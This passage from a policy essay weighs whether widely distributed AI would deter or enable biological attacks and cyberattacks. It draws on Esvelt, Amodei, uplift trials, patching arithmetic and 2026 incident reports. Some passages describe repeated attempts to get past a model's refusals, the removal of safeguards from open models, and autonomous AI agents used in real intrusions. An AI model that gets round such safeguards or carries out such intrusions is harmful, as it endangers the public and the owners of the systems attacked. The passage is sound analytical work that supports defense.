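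Making an attack easier may also change who can carry it out. The scientists in Sotos's count had spent years building careers that they would lose if they attacked anyone, but people who get the same ability from a downloaded model may not have. Sotos mentions the extreme case of someone who learns a civilization-ending technique in order to use it. The chance that this person attacks is 100%, and under Sotos's assumptions, the average good character of everyone else makes no difference.

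It would help to know *p*, but we can learn little about it from a peaceful period in which few people had the means to attack. With 1,000 holders and a *p* of one in a million, the chance of ten years without an attempt is 99%. With a *p* of one in a billion, it is almost 100%. A quiet decade therefore hardly helps to distinguish the two values.

With a million holders, a decade without an attack would be much better evidence about *p*. The chance of such a decade would be 99% if *p* were one in a billion, but only about one in 22,000 if *p* were one in a million. But society could collect that evidence only by first letting a million people have the weapon. Tabarrok cites the lack of a noticeable rise in biological attacks, which is evidence about people's restraint only if many of them could have carried one out.

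### How rare would-be mass killers have been

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who would kill millions if they could. The best-known candidates are organizations. Bostrom cites al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult. Both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would likely have used them. He adds that no non-state group is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon.

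Aum Shinrikyo had enough money and determination, but technical problems limited its weapons. According to *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an online essay about the spread of weapons, the cult tried to make weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax. Its members could not distinguish between natural strains of the bacterium that produces the toxin, and the anthrax they grew was a vaccine strain. They released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but impurities made it too weak to kill on a massive scale.

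The essay argues that the cult's weapons would have been many orders of magnitude more lethal if it had had more technical help. That is speculation, and expertise may not have been the only obstacle. Fearon points out that someone who learns to make a chemical or biological agent still has to manufacture and deliver it on an industrial scale, which poses other difficulties and is easier for the authorities to notice. He worries more about an agent that could spread by itself, because its maker would need much less of it.

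These cases show that lack of means, as well as lack of motive, has limited mass killing, but they don't show how much each contributed. Two organizations are very few in a world of billions, so the wish to kill on that scale seems rare. But the record may leave out people who would have tried if it had been easier, since someone who gives up on an impossible plan usually leaves no trace. The record may also exaggerate the danger, because seeking a terrible weapon takes less resolve than using it.

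Mass shootings are an uncertain guide to how many people would kill on a larger scale. The Las Vegas gunman was willing to die, but that doesn't mean he would have released a disease that might kill everyone he knew.

Even if Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda were the only groups of their generation with such ambitions, everyone else's safety depended heavily on their poor chances of success. If two groups each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2%. If better technical help raised each group's chance to 50%, that figure would rise to 75%, even with no new recruits.

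## Biological attack

Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people and injured hundreds more in the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon. In 2001 someone, apparently the biodefense researcher Bruce Ivins, carried out a series of attacks in the United States with anthrax bacteria. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cites both cases in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* and notes that neither involved a contagious agent. Each attacker could therefore harm only the people their own supply reached. Of all the ways people might misuse AI to cause destruction, biology worries Amodei most.

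A contagious agent keeps spreading after an attacker has used up his supply, unlike anthrax, where infecting 100 people leaves 100 people needing treatment. If he infects 100 people with a virus whose cases double every five days, there will be 6,400 cases a month later, most of them in people who were never near him.

Non-contagious biological weapons are more like guns than contagious ones are, although a large enough supply could still kill a great many people. Deterrence did not prevent the 2001 anthrax attacks, but American hospitals and police could still respond. The case against distributed AI is much stronger for pathogens that spread.

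### Testing the four conditions

Suppose a man releases a contagious virus in a busy airport. The travelers can't block the attack because they don't know it is happening. A householder can shoot at a burglar without hitting the neighbors, but anyone who retaliated with another virus would infect bystanders and probably his own side. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biotechnologist Kevin Esvelt argued that such agents would be strategically useless to states because they spread slowly and kill indiscriminately.

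The victims could still respond with arrest or military force if they knew whom to punish, but finding out may take a long time. Skilled attackers are often hard to catch. Amodei gives the example of Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Esvelt wants governments to get better at tracing a pathogen's origin from its genetic material and to combine this with ordinary intelligence work.

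He is wary of promising to retaliate, because a third party could release a pathogen and escape blame by making it look like a rival's work. A Hoover Institution report on biosecurity describes how somebody could fake the digital evidence of an attack when no virus ever existed, and a government could use it to justify sanctions or military action against an innocent country.

Whether an attacker has something to lose depends on who he is. Esvelt sorts those who might take an interest in pandemic pathogens into four groups:

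| Group | Number interested | What they want | Would threats deter them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful nations | Fewer than 15 | Knowledge | Yes |
| Rogue states | Fewer than 10 | A deterrent of their own | Yes |
| Extremists | More than 1,000 | Power to coerce others | Somewhat |
| Zealots | More than 1,000 | Mass death | No |

The numbers are Esvelt's rough expectations, and the last is the most doubtful because very few zealots have ever tried. But the table shows that deterrence works unevenly. Governments and extremists seeking concessions have something to lose, while a zealot wants to use the pathogen. Esvelt thinks a zealot will hold back only if he believes every available method will fail.

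Amodei suggests that so few zealots have succeeded because people able to release a plague have seldom wanted to kill strangers. Until now, such a person would probably have had a doctorate in molecular biology and, like the scientists Sotos counted, a career to lose. Amodei fears that AI will give the skills of a trained virologist to "the disturbed loner" who does want to kill.

One objection is that many known terrorists are fairly well educated. Amodei replies that this is to be expected if only skilled people can carry out a difficult attack, even if skilled people as a group are less inclined to violence. He points to school shootings, which require little skill, as a sign of who would act if the skill barrier fell.

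The hardest of the four conditions to meet is that one failure does limited harm. Esvelt observes that COVID-19, a relatively mild pandemic, killed more people than any nuclear device has. He worries most about someone releasing several pathogens at once in several airports, because food, water and power would stop if the workers who supply them were too sick or frightened to go to work. He doesn't consider this outcome especially likely, but he thinks the world should treat it as seriously as nuclear war.

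Amodei's most extreme example is "mirror life", organisms built from molecules that are mirror images of the usual ones. Existing organisms might be unable to digest them, so in the worst case they could crowd out all other life. Nobody has made a mirror organism, but a group of scientists concluded in 2024 that mirror bacteria might be possible within one to a few decades. Amodei fears that an AI far more capable than today's could make them possible sooner.

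A zealot with a contagious pathogen therefore meets none of the four conditions for mutual deterrence. A government with the same pathogen may meet three of them, if others can identify it as the attacker and strike back by other means. The argument that equally armed people will restrain one another fails most clearly for individuals, who are also the ones who would gain new abilities from distributed AI.

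### How fast a response would have to be

Amodei thinks attackers have an advantage in biology because pathogens spread by themselves, while detection, vaccination and treatment require organizing enormous numbers of people at short notice. Unless the response is extremely quick, he writes, "much of the damage will be done before a response is possible".

The omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus is a good test of this claim. Scientists can now design a vaccine within a day of reading a virus's genome, but testing, manufacturing and distribution take far longer. After COVID-19, the American government and the G7 group of rich countries set a goal of having a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a new virus. Esvelt points out that 100 days after South African scientists sequenced omicron in November 2021, it had infected a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe. He told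 80,000 Hours that 100-day vaccines would be "much too slow" against a virus released in several airports at once.

Suppose 100 people are infected at the start and cases double every five days. After 100 days, cases will have doubled 20 times, to about 100 million. If the attacker infects 1,000 people instead, the outbreak passes 100 million about 17 days sooner. The vaccine makers' 100 days begin only when somebody notices the outbreak. If that takes a month, the vaccine arrives on day 130 at the earliest, about a month after the 100 millionth case. Real outbreaks slow down as people stay at home or become immune, so these figures exaggerate the later stages.

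The same arithmetic applies to any measure that slows the spread. If people could lengthen the doubling time from five days to ten, there would be about 100,000 cases on day 100 instead of 100 million. A defense that halves the speed of an outbreak can therefore prevent nearly all the cases that would otherwise occur before a vaccine is ready.

People assert that offense has the advantage in biology more confidently than the formal evidence supports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review published by the British government, notes that one study suggests offense is currently favored. That study is *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and three colleagues at RAND. Its subtitle, *Identifying and Describing High-Level Asymmetries*, suggests that it describes how attack and defense differ rather than measuring what each costs. One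 such study can't settle whether offense has the advantage. The argument from speed is more persuasive, because anyone can check it against how fast omicron spread.

### Defenses that work against an unknown attacker

Esvelt agrees with Amodei about vaccines but is more hopeful about defense as a whole, because he would rather stop people from catching the disease. Clean air protects a person equally well whether the virus came from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or a bat, so it works even if nobody finds the attacker or knows there was one.

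Such a defense can stop an outbreak without blocking every infection. If each infected person would normally infect three others, filters and masks that block 70% of those infections cut the average to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. The most contagious diseases require much stronger defenses. Where nobody is immune, a person with measles can infect 15 others, so the defenses must block more than 93% of infections.

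Esvelt prefers to clean indoor air with germicidal light at wavelengths between 200 and 230 nanometers. This light kills viruses and bacteria in the air and on surfaces, but the outermost layers of human skin and eyes absorb it before it can do damage. He thinks lamps emitting this light might have stopped COVID-19 on their own if they had been common enough, though the lamps available in 2022 would probably not have contained something as contagious as measles.

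In 2022 the lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square meters. Researchers had done only a few studies of their long-term safety and had not tested how well the lamps stop diseases from spreading between people in real buildings. Esvelt wanted large trials, with lamps switched on at half of an employer's sites, chosen at random.

Stockpiled protective equipment can be put into use faster than a vaccine. Esvelt proposes equipping the people who provide food, water, power, law enforcement, health care and critical manufacturing, whom he estimates to be about a tenth of Americans. He thinks society could survive a very deadly pandemic if they felt safe enough to go to work. They would need battery-powered respirators that are comfortable for long shifts and still work when worn badly. Nobody had developed a suitable one when he wrote, but he thought doing so would require no scientific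 breakthrough.

Early warning makes these measures more useful. Esvelt proposes sequencing all the genetic material in sewage from airports and aircraft, then looking for any fragment that is becoming exponentially more common. Scientists don't need to know what they are looking for, so the method could catch a new virus, or one like HIV that spreads widely before people become ill. He estimated that covering all 328 American ports of entry would cost under $1 billion a year, and thought a basic worldwide system might cost only tens of millions. Such a system can detect a pathogen only after it has spread somewhat, and the warning is useful only if people can act on it.

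Controls on synthetic DNA could stop an attack before it begins. Laboratories buy custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and members of an industry group, who supply an estimated 80% of the market, voluntarily check their orders and customers for danger. Amodei notes that American federal law does not require such checks, and he cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. (Esvelt thinks that virus is unlikely to cause a pandemic now, because many people are already immune to its relatives.)

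Esvelt estimates that screening every DNA order could cut unauthorized access to dangerous DNA more than a hundredfold. Screening would do little against a well-equipped government laboratory, and small machines that make DNA on site could weaken it unless manufacturers build checks into them. Esvelt co-founded the foundation behind one of the screening systems, so his estimate deserves independent testing. But even a much smaller reduction would matter if most would-be attackers lack a laboratory that can make DNA.

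The defenses differ greatly in how soon they would begin to help:

| Defense | When it begins to help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Before an attack | Does not stop well-equipped attackers |
| Germicidal light and cleaner air | At the first exposure | Expensive, with little evidence from real buildings |
| Sequencing sewage | Once the pathogen is common enough to detect | Provides only a warning |
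| Stockpiled respirators | Within days of a warning | Somebody must develop, buy and distribute them first |
| New vaccines | About 100 days after sequencing, if governments meet their goal | A fast virus may already have infected much of the population |

Broad-spectrum vaccines and antiviral drugs, which would work against whole families of viruses, could help sooner if governments stockpiled them. Esvelt supports developing them but doesn't trust them as the main defense, because a capable attacker could look for a pathogen they don't stop.

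These measures would cost far more than carrying out a single attack, so biology may remain offense-dominant in the strict sense, but they could still be a good investment. Common infectious diseases cost the American economy about $300 billion in 2017, or roughly $2,000 per worker. If clean air prevented a quarter of that loss, it would save about $500 per worker a year, even without an attack.

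If the defenses became good enough, they could also deter attackers by denial, even zealots. The United States already advertises its stockpile of smallpox vaccine for this purpose. Esvelt warns that a pathogen that can no longer hurt a well-prepared country can still kill people in poorer ones, so he wants prepared countries to keep deterring its use.

Governments and employers would install most of these defenses, which would protect even people who had no AI. The defenses therefore aren't a form of mutual deterrence among armed individuals. Distributed AI might help scientists develop them sooner, but an ordinary person with a brilliant AI couldn't disinfect the air in an airport or manufacture vaccine for a city.

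### What AI adds for a novice

How much this matters today depends on whether AI helps people carry out biological attacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. But a person can read excellent instructions and still ruin an experiment, because laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually learn by working in a lab.

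Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on tasks that modeled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

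A trial randomly assigned 153 people to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

That result is very uncertain because there were so few successes. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Even if AI had cut people's chances of success by three-quarters or made them more than two and a half times as high, the trial would not reliably have detected the effect.

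Hong and colleagues found more signs that AI helped when they looked beyond the final result. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The share of people who reached a stage was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. They then pooled all the tasks in an analysis designed after the trial, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

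The participants' experience suggests why the benefit was small. The models gave useful step-by-step guidance for growing cells, but on a more specialized task they often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

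The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about today's AI, because the models it tested are more than a year old and developers have since released far more capable ones. The trial also did not test experts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing debate over whether AI mainly helps novices or makes skilled people more efficient. Esvelt estimated in 2022 that about 30,000 people with doctorates could already follow the simplest procedures for assembling a virus. He thought they lacked a credible example of a virus that would start a new pandemic. If he was right, AI that gave experts this missing knowledge could be more dangerous than AI that taught beginners to grow cells.

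Anthropic's own measurements were more worrying. Amodei writes that by mid-2025 AI was perhaps doubling or tripling people's chances of success in several relevant areas. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon, although earlier studies found little or no effect. These findings don't necessarily contradict the trial. Most published studies have tested planning or finding information rather than laboratory work, and a doubling lies within the trial's margin of error.

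In October 2025 an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* called the evidence on AI and biological weapons "limited and contested". By then OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken precautions without definite proof that their models were dangerous. OpenAI treated two of its systems as having "High capability" in biology, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. By January 2026 Amodei thought that models without safeguards were probably close to being able to guide someone with a science degree, but no biology degree, through the whole process of producing a biological weapon. His company, Anthropic, sells closed models and would gain from limits on open ones, but it also pays for its caution, since the filters that block help with biological weapons account for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users in some of its models.

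### Why safeguards matter less for open models

Safeguards make it harder to get dangerous help from a model that a company runs itself. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of requests related to biological weapons. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting through, a person who tried 50 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

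Amodei argues that people who coax a single fact out of a model often overestimate what they have achieved, because an unskilled attacker would need detailed help over weeks or months to build a biological weapon. Anthropic designs its filters to interrupt that process.

Such filters don't protect a model that people have downloaded and can modify. Developers can leave information about pathogens out of the training data, which may be harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that many of these methods have not been thoroughly tested.

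Specialized biological tools, which are AI models trained on biological data, raise the same problem. Scientists use them to design proteins or predict how a pathogen will behave. In one study the report describes, 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and more than 60% of those were fully open source. Another study found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Researchers have also used a model to generate a substantially altered virus, although it infects bacteria, not people.

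Scientists use the same tools to look for cures, so restricting them has a drawback. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports on a RAND team's work and a proposal for tiered access, which would still let legitimate scientists use the data most open to misuse. Axios notes that such limits could slow research. The blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, which cites the RAND study of offense and defense, recommends steering innovation instead, so that protective technologies advance faster than dangerous ones.

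### Whether anyone would choose a pathogen

Amodei thinks the best objection to his fears, though he seldom hears it, is that people who could carry out a biological attack may not want to. A contagious disease might infect the attacker and can't easily be aimed at the people he hates. It also offers little to someone who fantasizes about combat. Preparing an attack could take months, and many disturbed people lack the patience even with an AI to guide them.

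He considers this "very flimsy protection". The September 11 hijackers spent a long time preparing to die. The kinds of murder people commit also change without any change in technology. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, apparently because killers copied one another. A method that appeals to nobody now could become popular after one notorious success.

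Amodei still thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as the means become widespread. He worries about the total risk across millions of people over several years, which could be high even if each person is very unlikely to attack. The objection is strongest against predictions of immediate disaster, and less reassuring for someone deciding whether to publish a model that people can keep using for decades.

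### What Zuckerberg proposes

Wroe claimed in Open Forum that Zuckerberg "exempted biological threats" from his balance-of-power strategy, but the longer Meta essay, published later, takes a more complicated position.

Zuckerberg first applies the same general rule to bioterrorism as to cyberattacks, that defenders must always be stronger than attackers. With AI, he expects defenders to have more computing power and sometimes better models. He opposes restricting what individuals can do, arguing that wider access to scientific tools should reduce the danger in the long run.

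He treats biological and chemical weapons with "additional humility" because history offers few clues about how likely such attacks are. He observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, yet this has rarely become a significant problem. He suggests that attackers may lack the financial motive they have for cybercrime. If harmful cases begin to appear, he would adjust the strategy.

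In the meantime, he wants AI laboratories to keep reducing biological and chemical risks in their models. He asks governments to limit the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and to speed up approval of new treatments and vaccines.

Zuckerberg applies his general principle to biology too, but Wroe is right that he doesn't rely on ordinary people to check one another in that field. Model safeguards and control of materials both keep dangerous abilities away from some people. His position on materials is close to that of Amodei and Esvelt, who want suppliers to screen DNA orders. He disagrees with them mainly about how much else is needed, and how soon.

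His point about greater resources is weak in biology. Defenders start late, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

The absence of past attacks is no more reassuring here than in Tabarrok's argument, because few people had the skill to carry one out. We can also infer little about zealots from financial motives, since they aren't trying to make money.

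Waiting for evidence of harm before changing policy works only if the first harm is small enough to learn from, which is why Newton singled out engineered pandemics. If the first clear warning is the successful release of a contagious virus, governments will be changing their policies during a pandemic.

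## Cyberattack

The case for distributed AI is much stronger in software than in biology. A programmer can fix a flaw and send the fix to a million computers at almost no cost, and every computer that installs it is safe from that flaw. A new vaccine takes months to reach the public.

Many cyberattacks exploit vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an outsider make a program do something its maker never intended. Attackers and defenders can find these flaws with the same search. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, says in its guidance that it expects the most advanced AI models to help both sides find weaknesses faster, according to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*. Biology has no equivalent, because discovering how to make a dangerous virus does not also provide a cure.

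Zuckerberg's thought experiment about a cybersecurity superintelligence depends on attackers and defenders having equal tools, in which case whoever uses them first has the advantage. Suppose a new AI tool can find 100 flaws in a program. An attacker who runs it first has 100 ways in, but if the program's maker runs it before release and fixes all 100, the attacker will find nothing. The maker of a new program can always go first because nobody else has the code yet.

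Fixing most of the flaws in a system can still leave an attacker likely to succeed. If the maker fixes 90 of 100 flaws and an attacker finds ten of the original 100 at random, the chance that at least one of his ten remains unfixed is 67%. If the maker fixes 99, the chance falls to 10%.

### From discovery to repair

Most programs are already in use when somebody finds a flaw in them. A well-meaning researcher usually tells the maker privately, and the maker writes a patch, an update that removes the flaw. The maker publishes the patch with a description of the problem, and the flaw gets an entry in a public catalog called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Every organization that uses the program then has to install the patch on its own machines.

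Until a software flaw is announced, whoever finds it first has the advantage. An attacker who finds it first has a "zero-day", a flaw he can exploit before the maker knows about it. If a defender finds it first, the maker can work on a patch while attackers still don't know about the flaw.

Once the patch is public, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, see what changed, and work out how to break into machines that lack the update. Google's security researchers think attackers may now be using AI to do this faster. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news article about their findings, describes a flaw in BeyondTrust software that an AI research agent had found on its own. Within four days of the public announcement, one group was exploiting the flaw, and within seven days five more had joined in. Although the AI had found the flaw for the defenders, anyone who was slow to install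 the patch was in more danger than before.

A simple model shows how much speed matters. Suppose half of the remaining users install a patch in every period of *h* days. If attackers need *t* days to work out an exploit (a way of using the flaw), the share of users still exposed when they finish is (1/2)<sup>*t*/*h*</sup>. These figures are illustrative:

| Attackers finish after | Half install every 10 days | Half install every 3 days | Half install every day |
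|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12.5% exposed | 0.1% | almost none |
| 10 days | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 4 days | 76% | 40% | 6% |
| 1 day | 93% | 79% | 50% |

If AI cuts the time attackers need to exploit a patched flaw from 30 days to four and users install patches as slowly as before, the share of users still exposed when the attack is ready rises from 12.5% to 76%. To bring it back to 12.5%, half of the users who are still exposed would have to install the patch in each 32-hour period. AI that only helps software makers write patches sooner wouldn't change these figures, because attackers start work when the patch comes out.

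Some users get security fixes without doing anything. An email provider can protect all its customers at once by fixing the program on its own servers, and many browsers and phones update themselves. Businesses that run their own servers often test patches before installing them, because an update may break something else.

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates that will arrive as AI uncovers long-hidden flaws. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported his warning that companies and governments would have to update their systems quickly.

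Some systems cannot be patched. The maker may have gone out of business or stopped supporting the product, or the machine may be too old to run modern security software. IT Pro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* describes this problem in critical sectors such as energy, which rely on many old systems that were never designed to connect to the internet. In the model, everyone who uses such a machine stays exposed however long they wait.

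AI does not help attacker and defender equally here. If AI finds a flaw in a 25-year-old pump controller, an attacker can exploit the flaw immediately, while the owner can only disconnect the controller, put a protective barrier in front of it or replace it. A water company might need years to replace all its controllers, and an AI that was better at finding flaws would not shorten that by much.

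### Which side has more in its favor

Before AI became a factor, researchers had argued for decades about whether attackers or defenders had the advantage in computer security. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that scholars tend to think attackers do, but have reached no consensus. Glaser and Kaufmann proposed measuring the balance between armies by cost. This is especially hard in computer security, since Lohn and his colleagues had previously collected estimates of the cost of an attack that differed by a factor of a million.

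Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, gathered nine arguments for each side from earlier work and considered how AI might affect them. Two of the arguments, that an attacker needs only one success and that he must penetrate all the defenses, look contradictory but are true of different parts of an attack. He needs only one way into a network, but once inside he may have to get past several more barriers to reach anything valuable.

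Suppose a company has 50 machines on the internet and an attacker has a 2% chance of getting into each. He has a 64% chance of getting into at least one. If he must then pass five internal barriers, with a 50% chance at each, his overall chance falls to 2%. But if AI raises his chance at each internal barrier to 80%, his overall chance rises to 21%. Several mediocre defenses can add up to a good one, but they can lose most of their value when attackers get moderately better at beating each of them.

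Another argument in favor of defense is that defenders outnumber attackers, which resembles Altman's hope that the good majority's AIs would contain the bad actors' AIs. The argument is weak if each defender guards only their own network, because an attacker can pick the one with the poorest defenses, however well the others are protected. It is much stronger when defenders share their work, because one researcher who reports a flaw can protect every customer who installs the patch, including people who have no AI.

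Perhaps the best argument for defenders is that they control the terrain. An army has to defend the mountains and coasts it has, but a company can remove a connection, delete an old program or divide its network so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest. Unlike Garfinkel and Dafoe's border, a corporate network has an owner who can close most of the routes an attacker could take. AI could help with this work, though someone still has to decide that the business can do without a given connection.

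Of the attackers' advantages, the defenders' need for reliability is probably the hardest to overcome. A company's systems have to keep working while its staff defend them, whereas an attacker doesn't care if he breaks something. Lohn identifies 44 ways in which AI might affect computer security and conflict, but he concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer about whether AI will favor attack or defense. He describes his assessments as preliminary.

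### Dave Chismon's case that AI favors attackers

Dave Chismon, who is responsible for architecture at the NCSC, made the argument about reliability much more pointed in September 2026. His NCSC blog post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, begins with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones.

An AI agent works best when it can tell whether it has succeeded. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, explains that attackers can give an agent this feedback, because an exploit either works or doesn't. Defenders often can't, because a quiet network may be secure or may contain a hidden intruder.

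Defenders also have to act on live systems. A patch might stop employees from connecting to the office, or a new firewall rule might block customers' payments. Chismon points out that some company directors would see little difference between an attacker who takes down their computers and a defender who does it by mistake. He concludes that a person must weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows defenders down.

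Attackers can therefore tolerate a much higher error rate than defenders, even if both use the same model. An attacker's agent can fail in 999 of 1,000 attempts and still break in, but a defender's agent that makes one mistake in 1,000 changes to a live network may cause an outage.

Chismon's argument applies mainly to the end of the patching process. A developer who searches a program for flaws before release can tell clearly when an exploit works, and does no harm if the test crashes the program. IT Pro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* notes that the NCSC recognizes this kind of testing as a lower-risk use of automation. AI could therefore make new software safer quite quickly while doing much less for the old software running in hospitals and offices.

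One reply is that defenders know their own networks. They can see all the traffic, keep an accurate list of machines and test a change on a copy, while an intruder has to explore in secret. This advantage should make defensive agents safer to use, but many organizations have never used it well. Chismon suggests research on using AI to prove that an organization knows all the routes by which people connect to its systems, which would hardly be needed if defenders usually knew those routes.

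Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders* that attackers cannot safely let an agent act unsupervised either. He argues that an agent that scans the wrong target or leaves evidence could get its owner arrested, while an engineer whose AI breaks a company's remote access faces an awkward review or perhaps a lawsuit. He proposes that companies approve certain low-risk, reversible actions in advance so that nobody has to sign off on each one.

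Krell is right that failed attempts are risky for an attacker. If each of his 1,000 attempts has a one in 1,000 chance of leaving evidence that identifies him, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. How much this deters him depends on whether the police can reach him, and an attacker in a country that protects him may not mind being identified. Krell's proposal for defenders is more persuasive, and Chismon wants something similar. Chismon would have organizations judge an action by criteria such as how far its effects reach and whether they can undo it, and start with tasks such as summarizing reports for human analysts. He also says that making autonomous defense safe enough to use is an unsolved problem.

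### The evidence from 2026

The attacks that many people feared had not arrived by September 2026. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform attack and defense within months. Martin reported on September 22 that software makers had since issued patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

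Google's figures, published at the end of that month, show a fast increase in discovery. Greig reports that 5,045 vulnerabilities were disclosed in January and 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 in the first eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose from about 11 to about 18. Zero-days accounted for only part of this increase, rising from eight a month to 11 (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). Attackers exploited 0.23% of the disclosed flaws.

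A high number of disclosures can be good news, since manufacturers can now fix the disclosed flaws. The rise in exploited flaws is more worrying, but it would have been larger if attackers had kept pace with discovery.

The security company VulnCheck, which uses a broader count, identified nearly 500 known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* reports that these included 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. The median time between a flaw's publication and its confirmed exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers were already using by the day they were published also fell, from 29% to 23%. Patrick Garrity, who did the research, thinks the most advanced AI is so far more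 likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

Some of the best results came from models that only selected organizations could use. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave such organizations a powerful model to look for flaws, and it reported more than 23,000 findings. Infosecurity Magazine notes that only 126 of these had led to published CVE entries, and attackers had exploited only one of those. Many of the other findings may have been minor, or makers may still have been checking and repairing them. In either case, finding flaws had become much faster than dealing with them publicly.

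The British government has also used AI to find weaknesses in its own systems. In *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (Witts, 2026), Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, describes models that find weaknesses which would previously have taken weeks or months to find. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that a pilot called DROMOS found hundreds of potential problems in government code.

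These results support using AI for defense, but they are weaker evidence for giving everyone the same AI. Defenders in Project Glasswing had the strongest models first, and that head start may explain the low rate of exploitation. If attackers had received the same model on the same day, they could have searched the same programs while the programs' makers were still working through the 23,000 findings.

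In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and judged 80 nationally significant. The year before, it handled 429 incidents, nearly half of them nationally significant, according to TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025). These figures suggest a large improvement only if the agency counted and classified incidents the same way in both years.

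On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is about programs that direct AI agents through an intrusion. Security teams had built these programs for authorized tests of their own defenses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that one of them, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission. The NCSC said that attacks had become cheaper largely because the programs were widely available and attackers could combine them with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to closed ones.

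This is some of the most direct evidence against distributed AI in computer security, because the attackers used the openness that is supposed to protect their victims. Their attacks had become faster and cheaper, but the NCSC also said that they exploited no new weaknesses. An organization that had installed its patches and protected its passwords could have stopped many of these attacks without any AI.

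Tests suggest that attackers' tools will keep improving. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI, tests models on simulated networks called ranges, including one that takes an attacker 32 steps to complete. Leading models can now carry out such multi-step intrusions from start to finish without human help. On December 1, the NCSC announced that two models had solved the institute's hardest range, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. A simulated network can't show whether a model would escape notice in a real company. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC advises organizations to put fewer systems on the internet and install patches within hours. In the patching model above, a delay of hours rather than days would offset most of an attacker's gain in speed.

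### Hugging Face's attack logs

A July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is the best single example of why a defender might need an open-weight model. Fortune (2026) described it as apparently among the first real attacks by an autonomous AI. Hugging Face detected the intrusion partly with AI, then had to work out what the intruder had done. The Stack reported that the intruder had left more than 17,000 log entries.

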